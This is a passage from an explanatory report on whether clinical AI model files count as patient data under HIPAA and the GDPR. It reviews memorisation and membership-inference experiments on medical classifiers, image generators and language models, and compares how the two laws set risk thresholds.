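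The evidence differs too. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, so they often recur in a model's training data, and anyone can compare the model's output with the original. A discharge note may appear in the training data only once, and usually only the hospital can compare the output with the note.

In the Munich case, the copyright claim succeeded, but the court dismissed a claim that the chatbot had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The dismissed claim wasn't about data protection, but its failure shows that winning on copyright doesn't establish a violation of someone's personal rights.

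### Rare leaks and unworkable duties

The view faces a serious objection when a model file is very unlikely to reveal any given patient's data. Suppose there is a one-in-100,000 chance, for each of the hospital's 200,000 patients, that someone will extract their diagnosis from the model. If the whole file is personal data, the hospital owes duties to all of them, although nearly all will suffer no harm.

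But small individual risks add up. If the risks are independent, the expected number of exposed patients is two, and the chance of exposing at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^200,000 ≈ 86%

The GDPR also protects pseudonymised records that nobody ever traces to a patient, so data isn't exempt just because actual harm is rare.

Even so, the objection exposes a gap in the argument. Veale and colleagues rely on the GDPR's "reasonably likely" test without saying how often an attack must succeed, or how accurate its results must be, for a model to count as personal data.

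Opponents of AB 1008 raised a different objection, that organisations can't carry out data protection duties on model weights. The industry groups quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee said it would be "challenging or impossible" to answer access and deletion requests, because nobody can pick out one person's information and return it.

Technical difficulty alone doesn't determine what a model file contains. According to Francis and colleagues, an EDPB task force on ChatGPT said that organisations can't use technical impossibility to justify breaking the GDPR. The Munich court took a similar approach to copyright. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court acknowledged that developers can't easily remove training data from a model but still required them to prevent further infringements.

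A hospital can meet many of its duties without editing the weights. It can keep the file secure, tell patients who has received it, bind recipients by contract, or decide not to release it. Deleting one patient's data from a finished model is much harder, and giving each patient a veto over the model would be unreasonable. The objection therefore supports adapting some patient rights to models, but it gives little reason to deny that the file contains patients' data.

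## The view that the release should be judged, not the file

The Hamburg authority and Veale and colleagues reach opposite conclusions about model files, but both try to decide the file's legal status. Tonekaboni and colleagues would instead assess what people could learn from a model in the setting where they use it. Under this approach, the hospital might reasonably let its own doctors use version B, since they already have a duty of confidentiality, but refuse to post the same file online.

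They are machine learning researchers and legal scholars, and their August 2026 paper concerns clinical foundation models, large models that hospitals and companies can adapt to many tasks. They argue that HIPAA and the GDPR mainly govern how people collect, access and disclose data, and so give little guidance on information that leaks through a model's behaviour. They focus mostly on leaks in ordinary use rather than on deliberate attacks or dishonest staff.

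Seyedi, Xiong and colleagues had made the same complaint in 2021. In *An Analysis Of Protected Health Information Leakage In Deep-Learning Based De-Identification Algorithms*, they wrote that legal frameworks prohibit distributing patient data but "have not addressed this potential avenue" for leaking it. After finding no usable leak in their own model, they concluded, more permissively, that the law should weigh the benefits of sharing trained models against the risks.

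### Prior knowledge and what leaks

Tonekaboni and colleagues place each possible leak on two axes. The first is prior information, the least that someone must know about a particular patient to trigger or confirm the leak. At one end, the person knows nothing about any patient and asks the model for an example. At the other, they start with something linked to one patient, such as a medication list, a scan or a referral note. Public information can also fall at this end if it points to one patient, as a patient's post about a night in a sleep clinic does.

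The second axis is what the leak reveals. Linkable information, such as an unlabelled scan, has no name attached, but someone could connect it to a patient using other information. Identifiable information includes details such as a name or address.

The hospital would classify a release by the least prior information someone would need to extract patient data and the most sensitive information that could plausibly leak. This classification is a judgement rather than a score, and it can change when new people gain access or new information about patients appears. The hospital would test more broadly and restrict access further if a leak requires no knowledge of the patient, and would monitor more closely and respond more strongly if a leak names a patient.

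The approach grew out of earlier experiments in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, in which Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) prompted a model with nothing, then with a patient's age, then with the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the patient's record. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who worked on both papers, explains the reasoning in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI*. If an attacker needs the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests, she says, "there is very little risk of harm", because someone with that much of the record has little reason to attack the model.

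Her argument works when the attacker already has most of what the model could reveal. It is weaker when the attacker's prior information is harmless but the leak is serious, as in Knolle and colleagues' example of a routine blood test that reveals a person's cancer.

The first axis is also too coarse, because it counts both a medication list and appointment details as linkable information. Ronaghi and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Tonekaboni's, found that adding a name and a partial medication list to basic demographics revealed little more about patients in the training data than about similar patients outside it. Appointment details, however, revealed much more about the patients in the training data than about the others.

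The appointment details probably worked better because the training notes opened with them, so the prompt looked like the start of a real note. If so, which prompts trigger a leak depends partly on how the hospital formats its notes, and the hospital can't predict them just from how private each fact is.

On the second axis, Tonekaboni and colleagues say that sensitivity matters, but their two categories only distinguish how easily the information identifies someone. A named patient's HIV diagnosis and a named patient's sprained ankle would fall in the same category. The 2025 experiments were better in this respect because they tested specifically for stigmatized diagnoses, including infectious diseases, substance abuse and mental illness. Neither axis measures how often a model leaks, which a hospital would also need to know.

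### A brain scan from a generic prompt

Tonekaboni and colleagues apply the axes to six invented scenarios. In one, a company releases a model that generates brain MRI scans and was trained partly on de-identified scans of EU patients. A user asks for an image "with mild motion artifact" without mentioning any patient, and one of the results is a near-copy of a real patient's scan.

Experiments make this plausible. Dar and colleagues trained two generators on 1,000 brain scans and classed 37% of one generator's images and 51% of the other's as copies. If each image is independent, someone who requested five would have a 90% chance of receiving at least one copy from the first generator and a 97% chance from the second. A company's model might copy less if it were trained on more scans, since Dar and colleagues found that larger training sets reduced memorisation.

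The rates also depend on what counts as a copy. Dar and colleagues set their similarity threshold so that 5% of the training scans would match a real scan the generator had never seen. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI*, which describes another brain-scan generator, acknowledges that such criteria are "subjective and non-standardised". It also reports that the generator's artificial tumours resembled the training data more closely than its artificial healthy anatomy did. Patients with unusual tumours may therefore be easier to recognise and more likely to have their scans copied.

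The user needed no prior information, and the leak is linkable. But the actual risk is low unless the user knows where the scans came from or can confirm that a particular person's scan was in the training data.

HIPAA and the GDPR classify the copy differently. If the scans passed one of HIPAA's de-identification tests, HIPAA generally doesn't restrict the copy. Under the GDPR, the copy is personal data for anyone who has means reasonably likely to be used to link it to the patient, which may include another hospital that has scanned the same person. The GDPR classification follows the actual risk more closely here because it depends on what else the holder knows.

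### Another patient's details in a discharge note

In the second scenario, an automatic suggestion puts a line from one patient's discharge summary into another patient's note. The doctor has typed "Follow up with cardiology, Dr.", and the inserted line contains a doctor's name, a telephone number and the words "Patient: John D."

Tonekaboni and colleagues class the prior information as partly linkable because the doctor was writing about a cardiology appointment. But the appointment was for the patient the doctor was seeing, and the doctor knew nothing about John D. By the paper's definition, the leak required no information about the person it exposed. It therefore arguably belongs with the brain scan on the first axis and is worse on the second.

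The leaked line is PHI under HIPAA and personal data under the GDPR, so both laws cover it whether or not the model file itself contains PHI or personal data.

The harm depends on who reads the note. If the doctor notices the mistake and deletes the line, one person bound by confidentiality has learned that John D. had a cardiology appointment. If the first patient takes the note home, a stranger learns it too, and the patient might ring the wrong clinic. If the line were on a public website, anyone could read it. The information is PHI and personal data in each case, so the hospital can't tell from that label alone how urgently to respond.

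### A tissue slide and a cancer cohort

In the third scenario, which involves membership inference, a company has published a model that analyses tissue slides, trained on samples from breast cancer patients. A researcher has part of a slide with the identifiers removed, but knows which patient it came from. The model's internal representation of the slide and its confidence are more like its responses to training slides than its responses to comparable new ones. The researcher infers that the patient was in the breast cancer cohort, although the model has reproduced no image or record.

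The prior information and the leak are both linkable. How much the leak matters depends on what the researcher already knew. If a pathologist can already see the cancer on the slide, learning that the patient was in the cohort adds little. It would add more if the slide showed only healthy tissue, or if everyone in the cohort had also taken part in a drug trial.

Tonekaboni and colleagues used a stricter rule in their 2025 tests, under which a model passes the membership test only if no successful prompt singles out one person. The tissue-slide model would fail under that rule even if the researcher learned nothing new. The 2026 paper improves on this by emphasizing what the leak adds to an attacker's knowledge, but its test is harder to apply because the hospital has to guess what the attacker already knows. Average results may not help much either. According to Imperial College London,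 the study by Knolle and colleagues found that standard privacy evaluations can overlook serious risks to individual patients.

Under European law, this leak is fairly clearly health data, because it reveals that a known woman has had breast cancer. The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines recognise that membership can itself reveal something about a person, and give the example of someone inferring from supposedly anonymous data that Alex belongs to a rowing club. HIPAA's treatment of the leak is uncertain, because the slides had no identifiers, the model disclosed no record, and the rules don't address whether a sign of membership makes a difference.

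### The missing guidance

Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude that the law can treat leaks with very different risks similarly once the information falls into a protected category. This is a fair criticism of Safe Harbor, which applies the same list of identifiers to every release, but it applies less to Expert Determination and the GDPR, which already consider who receives the information and what else they could obtain.

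The paper also doesn't cite Opinion 28/2024, in which the EDPB set out a test for this kind of leakage. Hospitals in Europe lack a way to measure whether they have met the test. The gap is wider in the United States, because HHS has said that a prediction model can hold protected information but has set no test for releasing such a model.

Three things are missing under both laws:

| Missing rule | HIPAA | GDPR |
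|---|---|---|
| A required leakage test | Safe Harbor requires none, and an expert may choose the method under Expert Determination | The EDPB lists attacks to consider but makes none compulsory |
| A numerical threshold | The risk must be "very small" | The likelihood must be "insignificant" |
| A trigger for acting on a detected leak | General duties only | General duties only |

In slides for a webinar, the EDPB (2025) repeated its list of possible attacks among the "elements to assess a claim of anonymity". The list doesn't specify which attacks a hospital should run, how many times, or how much the simulated attacker should know, so two hospitals could test identical models and report very different results. One might prompt its model with patients' ages and find almost nothing, while the other might use appointment details and find whole passages of patients' notes.

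Researchers choose their own thresholds for flagging a case. The 2025 experiments flagged one when a sensitive diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the records the model generated from a prompt. One prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls and contained no clear sign of a drinking problem, but 31% of the resulting records included alcohol abuse. The researchers would not have flagged this case with a threshold of 35%. They called their figure conservative, but no regulator has said whether 30% is too high or too low.

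Suppose the hospital tests version B 10,000 times and it repeats one patient's note once. General rules on security and data breaches may apply, but neither law specifies whether that result alone obliges the hospital to retrain the model, limit access or withdraw it. Tonekaboni and colleagues write that "clear, testable criteria are still needed" for this decision. Under the EDPB's draft, anonymous data becomes personal again if the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant. But the draft describes periodic reassessment only as good practice and gives no figure at which the status changes.

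### The loss of a checklist

Judging the release fits the risk better than either view of the file, because the same model can be fairly safe on a ward and dangerous on a public website. It is also harder for hospitals. A privacy officer can check whether 18 listed identifiers are gone, but judging a release requires predicting who will use the model, what they will know and what they could extract, and an investigator may later disagree.

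The EDPB's draft describes a similar trade-off for anonymisation. Under the contextual approach, an organisation assesses what each possible holder of the data could do. This follows the legal standard closely, but the organisation may wrongly conclude that data is anonymous because it doesn't know what someone can do. Under the simplified approach, the organisation ignores differences between holders. It may treat some anonymous data as personal, but it can be more confident that any data it classes as anonymous is anonymous.

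An organisation can also combine the two, starting with the simplified approach and considering context only if it finds a possible way to identify someone. This would restore some certainty for the hospital, because it would not have to make predictions about the users of a model that passed the first step. Version B would almost certainly fail that step, so the hospital would have to do the harder assessment. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the consultation on the draft ran until 30 October.

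A flexible standard also lets vendors argue for lighter review. Peter Grantcharov and David Knobel, in the Fierce Healthcare article *Hospital AI committees are asking the wrong privacy question*, object to committees that ask only whether a developer used PHI for training. Grantcharov is the chief technology officer of Aimbient, formerly Surgical Safety Technologies, and Knobel is a legal adviser to the company.

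Grantcharov and Knobel's best example is a model that only marks the parts of a video that need blurring. It can't reproduce a patient's history, and if a hospital refuses to let a company train it on real footage, more staff may have to watch unblurred recordings. The two-axis framework doesn't account for that added exposure. But Grantcharov and Knobel also want committees to look for a "credible path" from the model to a patient, and the vendor often knows most about the possible paths. A hospital that relies on the vendor's description may review the model less strictly than it should.

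Tonekaboni and colleagues only partly answer the worry about certainty. They want safeguards to be tailored to each model and setting "rather than prescribed through fixed technical requirements", but they also want testable criteria. Regulators could reconcile these aims by requiring the same tests everywhere and varying the acceptable result. For example, they could require every hospital to prompt its model with demographics, then appointment details, then part of a note, and allow less leakage from a model anyone can download than from one used on a single ward. The paper recommends several kinds of audit but sets no pass mark for any.

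### Files with no fixed setting

An open download is the hardest case for this view because once the hospital posts version B, a billing clerk with a list of appointments can download it as easily as a researcher can. The EDPB's draft says anybody may be able to access publicly available data. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make identification cheaper and faster, so an assessment could go out of date while copies of the file remain in use.

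The hospital therefore has to assume that someone will already know whatever a patient's relatives, colleagues or insurers could plausibly know. The first axis then does little to lower the estimated risk. The second still helps, because a model that has retained only general patterns can't reveal a patient's record, however much the recipient knows. The estimated risk of an open release thus depends mainly on what the model has retained, so judging the release is close to judging the file.

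Signed terms define the setting of a release more clearly, but the draft warns against relying on them alone. A contractual ban on identifying people doesn't count as a legal prohibition, and the EDPB would accept contract terms only as a complement to technical measures.

Tonekaboni and colleagues recognise that downloadable weights are riskier and suggest restricting access to models that could reveal a patient from limited or public information. They also want developers to keep testing after release, and to restrict access and repair the model if they find a leak. A hospital can do all of this for a model on its own server, but not for copies that other people have downloaded.

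## How much clinical models leak in experiments

If the risk of an open release depends mainly on what the model has retained, a hospital needs to know roughly how much clinical models retain. In published experiments, the amount ranges from nothing the researchers could detect to long passages of a named patient's notes. This range reflects differences in both the models and what the researchers measured.

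### Membership inference, patient by patient

The most detailed results on membership inference are in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, which Knolle and colleagues published in *Nature* in June 2026. They used seven datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of skin photographs, retinal images, mammograms, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and emergency department records. The smallest contained 16,523 images and the largest 418,007 records. All their models were classifiers, which take a scan or a record and return a probability for each possible diagnosis or outcome, but can't generate text or images.

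The simulated attacker could query a model but not open its file. Georg Kaissis, one of the study's senior authors, says in a university press release (Hellmich, 2026) that an attacker needs access to the model, a record to test (perhaps one stolen in a cyberattack), and computers running models trained on similar data. The attacks also used the correct answer for each record, such as the patient's actual diagnosis.

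Earlier audits usually attacked every record in a dataset and reported one overall measure, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the attack gives a random record from the training data a higher score than a random record outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Knolle and colleagues instead calculated a score for each record. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so that about 100 models had trained on any given record and about 100 had not. They then compared how confident the two groups of models were about that record:

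AUC(x) = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here μ_in and σ_in² are the mean and variance of the confidence values (on a logarithmic scale) from models that trained on record x, μ_out and σ_out² are the mean and variance from models that did not, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the means for one X-ray are 2.0 and 1.9, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups. The AUC is then about 0.59, so the attacker learns little. If the means are 2.0 and 1.0, the AUC is about 0.99.

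A patient's score is the highest score among their records, because linking even one record to the training data shows that the patient was in it. This is a worst case, since it assumes the attacker has the patient's most exposed record.

The attacks did little better than guessing by the usual measure. But every dataset contained a small group of patients with high individual exposure scores, some close to 1.

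Those people were often unusual within their dataset. Knolle and colleagues compared the highest-scoring 1% of records with the whole dataset. In the emergency department data, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared 2.3 times as often as expected. Records from Black patients appeared 31% more often than expected, and those from patients with cancer 18% more often. In the mammogram data, scans with findings suspicious for cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, even though the models were trained only to predict breast density and were never given the tumour findings.

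A model can learn a common type of scan from thousands of examples, but it has few examples of a rare type, so a single patient's scan can influence it more. But group size explained only part of the difference in patients' exposure, so a hospital can't find its most exposed patients just by looking for small groups.

Attackers didn't always need the whole record. The emergency department models used 64 facts about each patient. When the attacker had only 20 of them, covering age, sex, vital signs and the main complaint, the attacks were generally weaker, but some patients still had high scores. The same was true of ECGs when the attacker had only one of the 12 leads.

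The number of exposed patients also rose steeply with larger models. For the skin photographs, Knolle and colleagues counted images with a score of at least 0.95:

| Model, in order of increasing capacity | Share of images scoring at least 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | None |
| Larger convolutional network | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, 64 × 64 pixel images | 1 in 1,000 |
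| Vision transformer, 128 × 128 pixel images | 1 in 10 |

The two transformers have the same design but take images of different sizes, so the last jump may be due more to sharper images than to extra parameters. If so, the main results could understate the risk for real hospital models, because the researchers shrank most of their images to 64 × 64 pixels to save computing time.

The larger models were also much better at classifying skin disease, so a hospital would give up accuracy by choosing a smaller one. In the chest X-ray results from Stanford, however, the transformers increased the risk without matching the diagnostic accuracy of the convolutional networks.

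The researchers ran most of these attacks on models they had trained for the purpose. They also attacked two chest X-ray models that anyone can download, with AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65, using one other published model for comparison and no special hardware. These results weaken Jebreel and colleagues' objection that successful attacks take too much computation.

However, those two scores may partly reflect differences between two hospitals' X-rays. One model was trained on images from Stanford and the other on images from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and each hospital's images served as the non-members for the other's model. Those differences would be less help to someone who already knows that a patient had an X-ray at Stanford and wants to know whether Stanford used it for training.

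### Memorised detail or ordinary prediction

Unlike classifiers, which return only probabilities, some clinical models generate a patient's likely medical history. In 2025 experiments, Tonekaboni and colleagues tested one of these, EHRMamba2, which takes a sequence of medical codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests and predicts the codes that follow. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified records from the same Boston hospital, so the researchers could compare its output with real training records. They simulated an attacker who could only send prompts to the model.

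To look for leaked diagnoses, Tonekaboni and colleagues took the start of a patient's record, removed any codes directly related to a sensitive condition, and had the model generate many continuations. They flagged the record if the condition appeared in more than 30% of them.

| Condition | Flagged with demographics only | With 10 codes | With 20 codes | With 50 codes | Correct at 50 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
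| Infectious disease | 0 | 6 | 8 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 0 | 49 | 41 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental illness | 0 | 8 | 11 | 202 | 72% |

Given only demographics, the model flagged nobody. Even with 50 codes, it found only 11% of the patients with mental illness and 2% of those with an infectious disease. The rise in flagged records doesn't show how much the model memorised, because a doctor who read more of a record would also make better guesses. In one flagged case, the prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, which the researchers regarded as reasonable inference.

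For suspicious cases, they also changed details that might identify the patient, left the rest of the prompt alone, and checked whether the prediction changed. If the model predicts hepatitis C for a 52-year-old but not for a 51-year-old with the same codes, it has probably memorised a particular patient. In the two cases they describe in detail, the predictions were similar for people of similar ages, which suggests the model had learned a general pattern.

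This test can miss a leak. Age was the only demographic fact the model used, and the medical codes in the prompt may identify a memorised record even after someone changes the age. An unchanged prediction is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't memorise the patient's record.

Other tests found little leakage. The generated histories that most closely matched real ones consisted largely of routine laboratory tests with normal results. Classifiers meant to recover sensitive diagnoses from the model's internal representations did no better than chance. A membership test on 10,000 records, using up to 1,024 codes from each, found no statistically significant difference between records inside and outside the training data.

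An attacker would thus have needed much of a patient's record to get anything sensitive from this model. Ghassemi argues that such an attacker has little reason to attack the model, but this depends on few people holding partial records. Ouyang reports in *MIT scientists, including an IMES faculty member, investigate memorization risk* that the US health department counted 747 breaches of health information over 24 months, each affecting more than 500 people. Someone who bought part of a record from one of those breaches might want the rest.

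### Copied scans

The image generators that Dar and colleagues tested leaked much more. On average, 37.2% of the training images appeared as copies in the output, and 68.7% of the generated images were copies. These averages weight seven combinations of dataset and generator equally, so a collection of 242 scans counts at least as much as one of 10,000.

| Training data | Training images | Memorised | Generated images that were copies |
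|---|---|---|---|
| CT of heart arteries | 242 | 41–44% | 83–92% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 40–48% | 76–87% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 25–31% | 37–51% |
| X-ray | 10,000 | 33% | 55% |

To find copies, the researchers trained a separate network to convert each image into a short list of numbers. It learned to give similar numbers to an image and its mirrored or rotated versions, and different numbers to images of different patients. The researchers measured how closely each training image matched its nearest generated image, and counted matches above their similarity threshold as copies.

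A person also labelled 100 pairs by eye for each combination, except one combination whose images were too poor to judge. The software found 81% to 100% of the copies that the person identified, and correctly classified 86% to 95% of the other images as not copies.

A more telling check used real scans that were not used in training. If the method merely picked out scans that looked alike, it would have flagged many of these as copied too. It flagged 2.2% of the brain MRIs and 5.9% of the X-rays, compared with 31% and 33% of the images used to train the same generators. Most of the reported copying therefore seems to be real.

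It is less certain how exact the copies are. Two experts each examined 25 of the supposed brain MRI copies. One found no exact copies, 22 with small structural differences and three that weren't copies at all. The other found 12 exact copies, 12 with small differences and one that wasn't a copy. The details missing from the inexact copies included blood vessels, which may matter more to a doctor than to someone trying to recognise a patient.

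When Dar and colleagues doubled the X-ray collection from 10,000 images to 20,000, with the same number of passes through the data, the share of images memorised fell to about 18%, but the number memorised rose slightly, from roughly 3,300 to 3,500. Longer training increased memorisation, while training on flipped and rotated versions of the images reduced it, to 5.6% for the X-rays.

The amount of copying also depended on the type of generator. All the figures in the table are for latent diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image. A generative adversarial network, in which one network is trained to produce images that a second can't distinguish from real ones, made X-rays of reasonable quality with no genuine copies. The journal version, which Dar and colleagues published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in August 2025, reports the same averages and concludes that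 diffusion models copy more but produce better images.

The detection method compared generated images with the training scans, so the experiment doesn't show that a stranger without those scans could tell which images are copies. However, there were almost twice as many copies as memorised scans, so the generators must have copied some scans more than once. A stranger who saw nearly the same knee repeatedly could still reasonably suspect that it belonged to a real patient.

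### Language models from 2021 to 2026

Two early studies found little leakage from models trained on clinical text. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on notes from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston collection. They tried to extract patients' names and associated conditions, but simple methods recovered nothing meaningful. The same year, Seyedi and colleagues attacked a model that finds names and other identifiers in notes so that software can remove them. Their attacker had the full reports except for the patient's name, and tested more than 80,000 surnames to see which one the model handled as if it had seen it in training. In the attacker's best case the true name ranked 38th, and in the others it ranked well below 100th.

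Neither model was built to write notes, as many newer clinical models are. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), an early report on Llemr, a model that answers clinical questions, found "limited but measurable privacy leakage". *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) included a model tuned on 10,000 inpatient records. According to Ronaghi and colleagues, the attacker in that study supplied the beginning of a patient's note and checked whether the model continued it word for word. This test shows what a model has retained, but few outsiders have the beginning of a patient's note, which the attack requires.

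Ronaghi and colleagues instead varied what the attacker knew. They trained the model for three passes over notes from 26,948 patients at 192 small family practices. They selected only patients with at least one of the six sensitive diagnoses, to study the people a leak would harm most. For each diagnosis, they calculated an AUC to measure how well the output separated people with the diagnosis from those without it.

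| What the attacker knows | Average AUC, patients in training data | Difference from similar patients outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts such as age and occupation | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Those facts and the name | 0.57 | +0.02 |
| Those facts, the name and some medications | 0.59 | +0.02 |
| Name, date of birth and details of the last appointment | 0.74 | +0.22 |

With the appointment details, the AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. The prompt described only the latest visit, but the output that matched a patient's notes came from almost three different notes on average. One appointment reminder could therefore bring up text from several earlier visits.

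Every time the model's output disclosed HIV after this prompt, it was correct. Its accuracy could be much lower outside the test group, because about half the patients in that group had HIV, compared with 0.9% of those in the training data. For example, a test on 200 people couldn't rule out that the model correctly discloses HIV for half the patients who have it and wrongly for 1% of the others. At those rates, 98% of its disclosures would be correct in the test group, but only 31% among patients like those in the training data. The AUCs also exclude outputs that didn't mention the diagnosis, and on average across the prompts, only about a third of outputs mentioned HIV.

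When the attacker had the appointment details, boilerplate made up 36% of the matching text. Of the matching passages, 45% also appeared in other patients' notes, and about 5% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients.

Despite these qualifications, this is the best evidence on what might happen if the hospital released version B, because the tested model had trained on identified notes and could write new ones. It probably overstates the risk for version A, because the hospital had removed the names and dates from that version's notes, and a prompt built from an appointment reminder would match far less of its training text. Ronaghi and colleagues tested the model before any further training to follow instructions. Such training could make a model less likely to continue a note or more willing to answer questions about a patient.

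Balachandran (2026), in *Osler*, published the weights of two medical language models in November 2026, along with a much more favourable audit. The models choose between given answers to questions such as whether a discharge summary supports a diagnosis. About 35% of their training examples came from MIMIC-IV.

For the membership test, Balachandran compared 2,000 examples that both models had trained on with 2,000 from later admissions. The AUCs were 0.588 for the larger model and 0.564 for the smaller. But the models already scored about 0.54 before this training, because the later admissions differed somewhat in wording and types of case. Training therefore raised the AUCs by 0.047 and 0.025, both within a limit of 0.05 that Balachandran had set in advance. The 95% confidence interval for the larger model's increase ran from 0.032 to 0.063, so the true increase could be above the limit.

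For the extraction test, Balachandran gave the smaller model the first 128 tokens of each of 300 discharge notes. The model never matched more than one consecutive token of the text that followed. Its training had rewarded choosing the right answer rather than continuing the note. A model that could write ordinary discharge notes would match longer runs of standard wording by chance, so the result probably reflects this model's poor clinical writing more than what it has retained.

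The larger model has no component for generating text, so Balachandran calls extraction from it structurally impossible. That is true of the model as published, but anyone who downloads the weights could try to add such a component, and the audit didn't test this.

### Why the results differ

How much a model leaks depends heavily on the kind of model, even with the same data. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds on the same emergency department records, again comparing models trained on a patient's records with models that weren't. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the predictions differed significantly for 93.5% of training records. The figure was 3.6% for a neural network and 0.8% for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method.

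A statistically significant difference can be too small for an attacker to use, since 100 models on each side are enough to detect slight shifts. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that older methods are safe. Random forests, which hospitals often use to predict outcomes from tables of patient data, memorised far more than the neural network did in this experiment.

For models that generate output, leakage also depends on the training task. A note-writing model lowers its training error by reproducing patients' sentences, and an image generator does so by reproducing scans. A model that only has to choose the right billing code reduces its error much less by memorizing a note's exact wording. Balachandran's finding of no extraction is therefore compatible with Ronaghi and colleagues' finding of extensive extraction, and it gives the hospital little reassurance about version B.

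Repetition also helps explain the gap. Only 3.9% of the patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' training data had a single visit. Of the copied passages that were revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes, so the model was trained on them repeatedly over three passes through the data. By contrast, each of Balachandran's models used only about 15% of the available training examples.

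Repeated records can also lead researchers to underestimate membership risk. In early tests, Knolle and colleagues split their data by record, so a patient could have one X-ray in the training half and a similar one in the other. A model that hadn't trained on the first X-ray might then have trained on the second, which made it look more like the models that had trained on the first. The measured risk for such patients was too low until the researchers split the data by patient.

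The results disagree partly because they describe different things. The membership tests on EHRMamba2 and Osler averaged scores over thousands of records, and an average can hide a few badly exposed patients. If 100 patients out of 10,000 have a score of 0.99 and everyone else has 0.5, the average is 0.505. Both models could have such patients, and neither published average would reveal them. The highest scores in the *Nature* study are not typical, because most patients in it faced little risk.

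Researchers also disagree about whether revealing that a patient's data was in the training set is a harm. Domingo-Ferrer doubts that attackers can often be certain of it, and Tonekaboni and colleagues say the harm depends on what new information the discovery gives the attacker. In Hellmich's press release, Moritz Knolle gives the example of a person who recovered from cancer years ago and applies for extra health insurance. If the insurer learns that the person's data helped train a tumour model, it may charge more without explaining why.

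Memorisation can also harm patients even when nobody attacks the model. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle and colleagues used ECGs, chest X-rays and emergency department records to test what happens when a patient whose old records trained a model returns for a new examination. Models trained on the patient's earlier records were more likely to miss a new condition than models that weren't. If the patient's health was unchanged, the models trained on those records did better than they should have.

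Most of the shifts in predictions were small, and with the random forest, only 2.25% of later emergency records showed a significant shift. But across the datasets, a few predictions shifted by more than 70 percentage points, and some ECG predictions shifted for records made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. Later records also gave some evidence of membership in the training data, so an attacker might not need the exact record that was used to train the model.

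This harm falls mainly on patients of the hospital that trained the model, because they are most likely to return and have the same model assess them. Keeping the model file private would not protect them. De-identification makes the problem harder to fix, because a hospital can't easily tell which returning patients are in its training data once it has removed the names.

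## How small the risk must be, and for whom it is judged

A hospital that has measured how often its model leaks patient data still has to decide whether the result is acceptable. HIPAA's Expert Determination test allows a "very small" risk of identification, and the EDPB reads the GDPR as allowing only an "insignificant" likelihood. Despite the similar wording, the tests differ on who might identify a patient, what that person might know, and what counts as identifying someone.

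### The wording of the two tests

| | HIPAA, Expert Determination | GDPR, Recital 26 and EU case law |
|---|---|---|
| How likely | The risk is "very small" | The likelihood is "insignificant" |
| Who might identify someone | "An anticipated recipient" | The controller or "another person" |
| Using what | The information, plus "other reasonably available information" | All the means "reasonably likely to be used" |
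| To achieve what | Identifying a person the information is about | Identifying a person directly or indirectly, for example by singling them out |
| Who makes the judgement | A qualified expert, who documents it | Whoever claims that the data is anonymous, though an authority or court may disagree |

Neither test requires zero risk. The word "insignificant" comes from the EU's Court of Justice, not the GDPR. The Court used it to describe the risk when identifying someone would be impossible or illegal, or would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The European test therefore depends partly on effort, so an identification that would take a team of investigators a year might not count.

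HIPAA's test covers only the risk that an "anticipated recipient" could identify a patient. An expert who assesses a model file for release to one university laboratory can mostly ignore what patients' neighbours know, because the neighbours won't receive the file. By contrast, the EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines list rogue employees and cybercriminals among the people an assessment may have to consider.

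The EDPB defines identification broadly, as distinguishing a person from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. In its example, many people on a street wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit is walking a dog. That description identifies the person even if nobody knows their name. HHS concentrates instead on linking a record to a source that contains names, such as a voter list.

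### The figures experts use

HHS says that no numerical level of risk counts as "very small" in every case. The expert sets the level according to what the recipient could do, so a dataset that is acceptable in one setting may not be in another. HHS can ask to see the expert's methods and results.

One common measure is k-anonymity, which requires every record to match at least k − 1 others on the features a recipient might know. If k is 11, someone who knows a patient's age, sex and district will find at least 11 matching records and have at most a 1-in-11 chance of picking the right one. HHS sets no universal value for k.

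Some agencies have set figures for their own purposes. The agency that runs Medicare doesn't let researchers publish counts of 1 to 10 patients from its data. The European Medicines Agency's guidance on publishing clinical trial reports suggests a maximum re-identification risk of 0.09, or about 1 in 11. An expert might borrow one of these figures, but neither defines "very small" under HIPAA.

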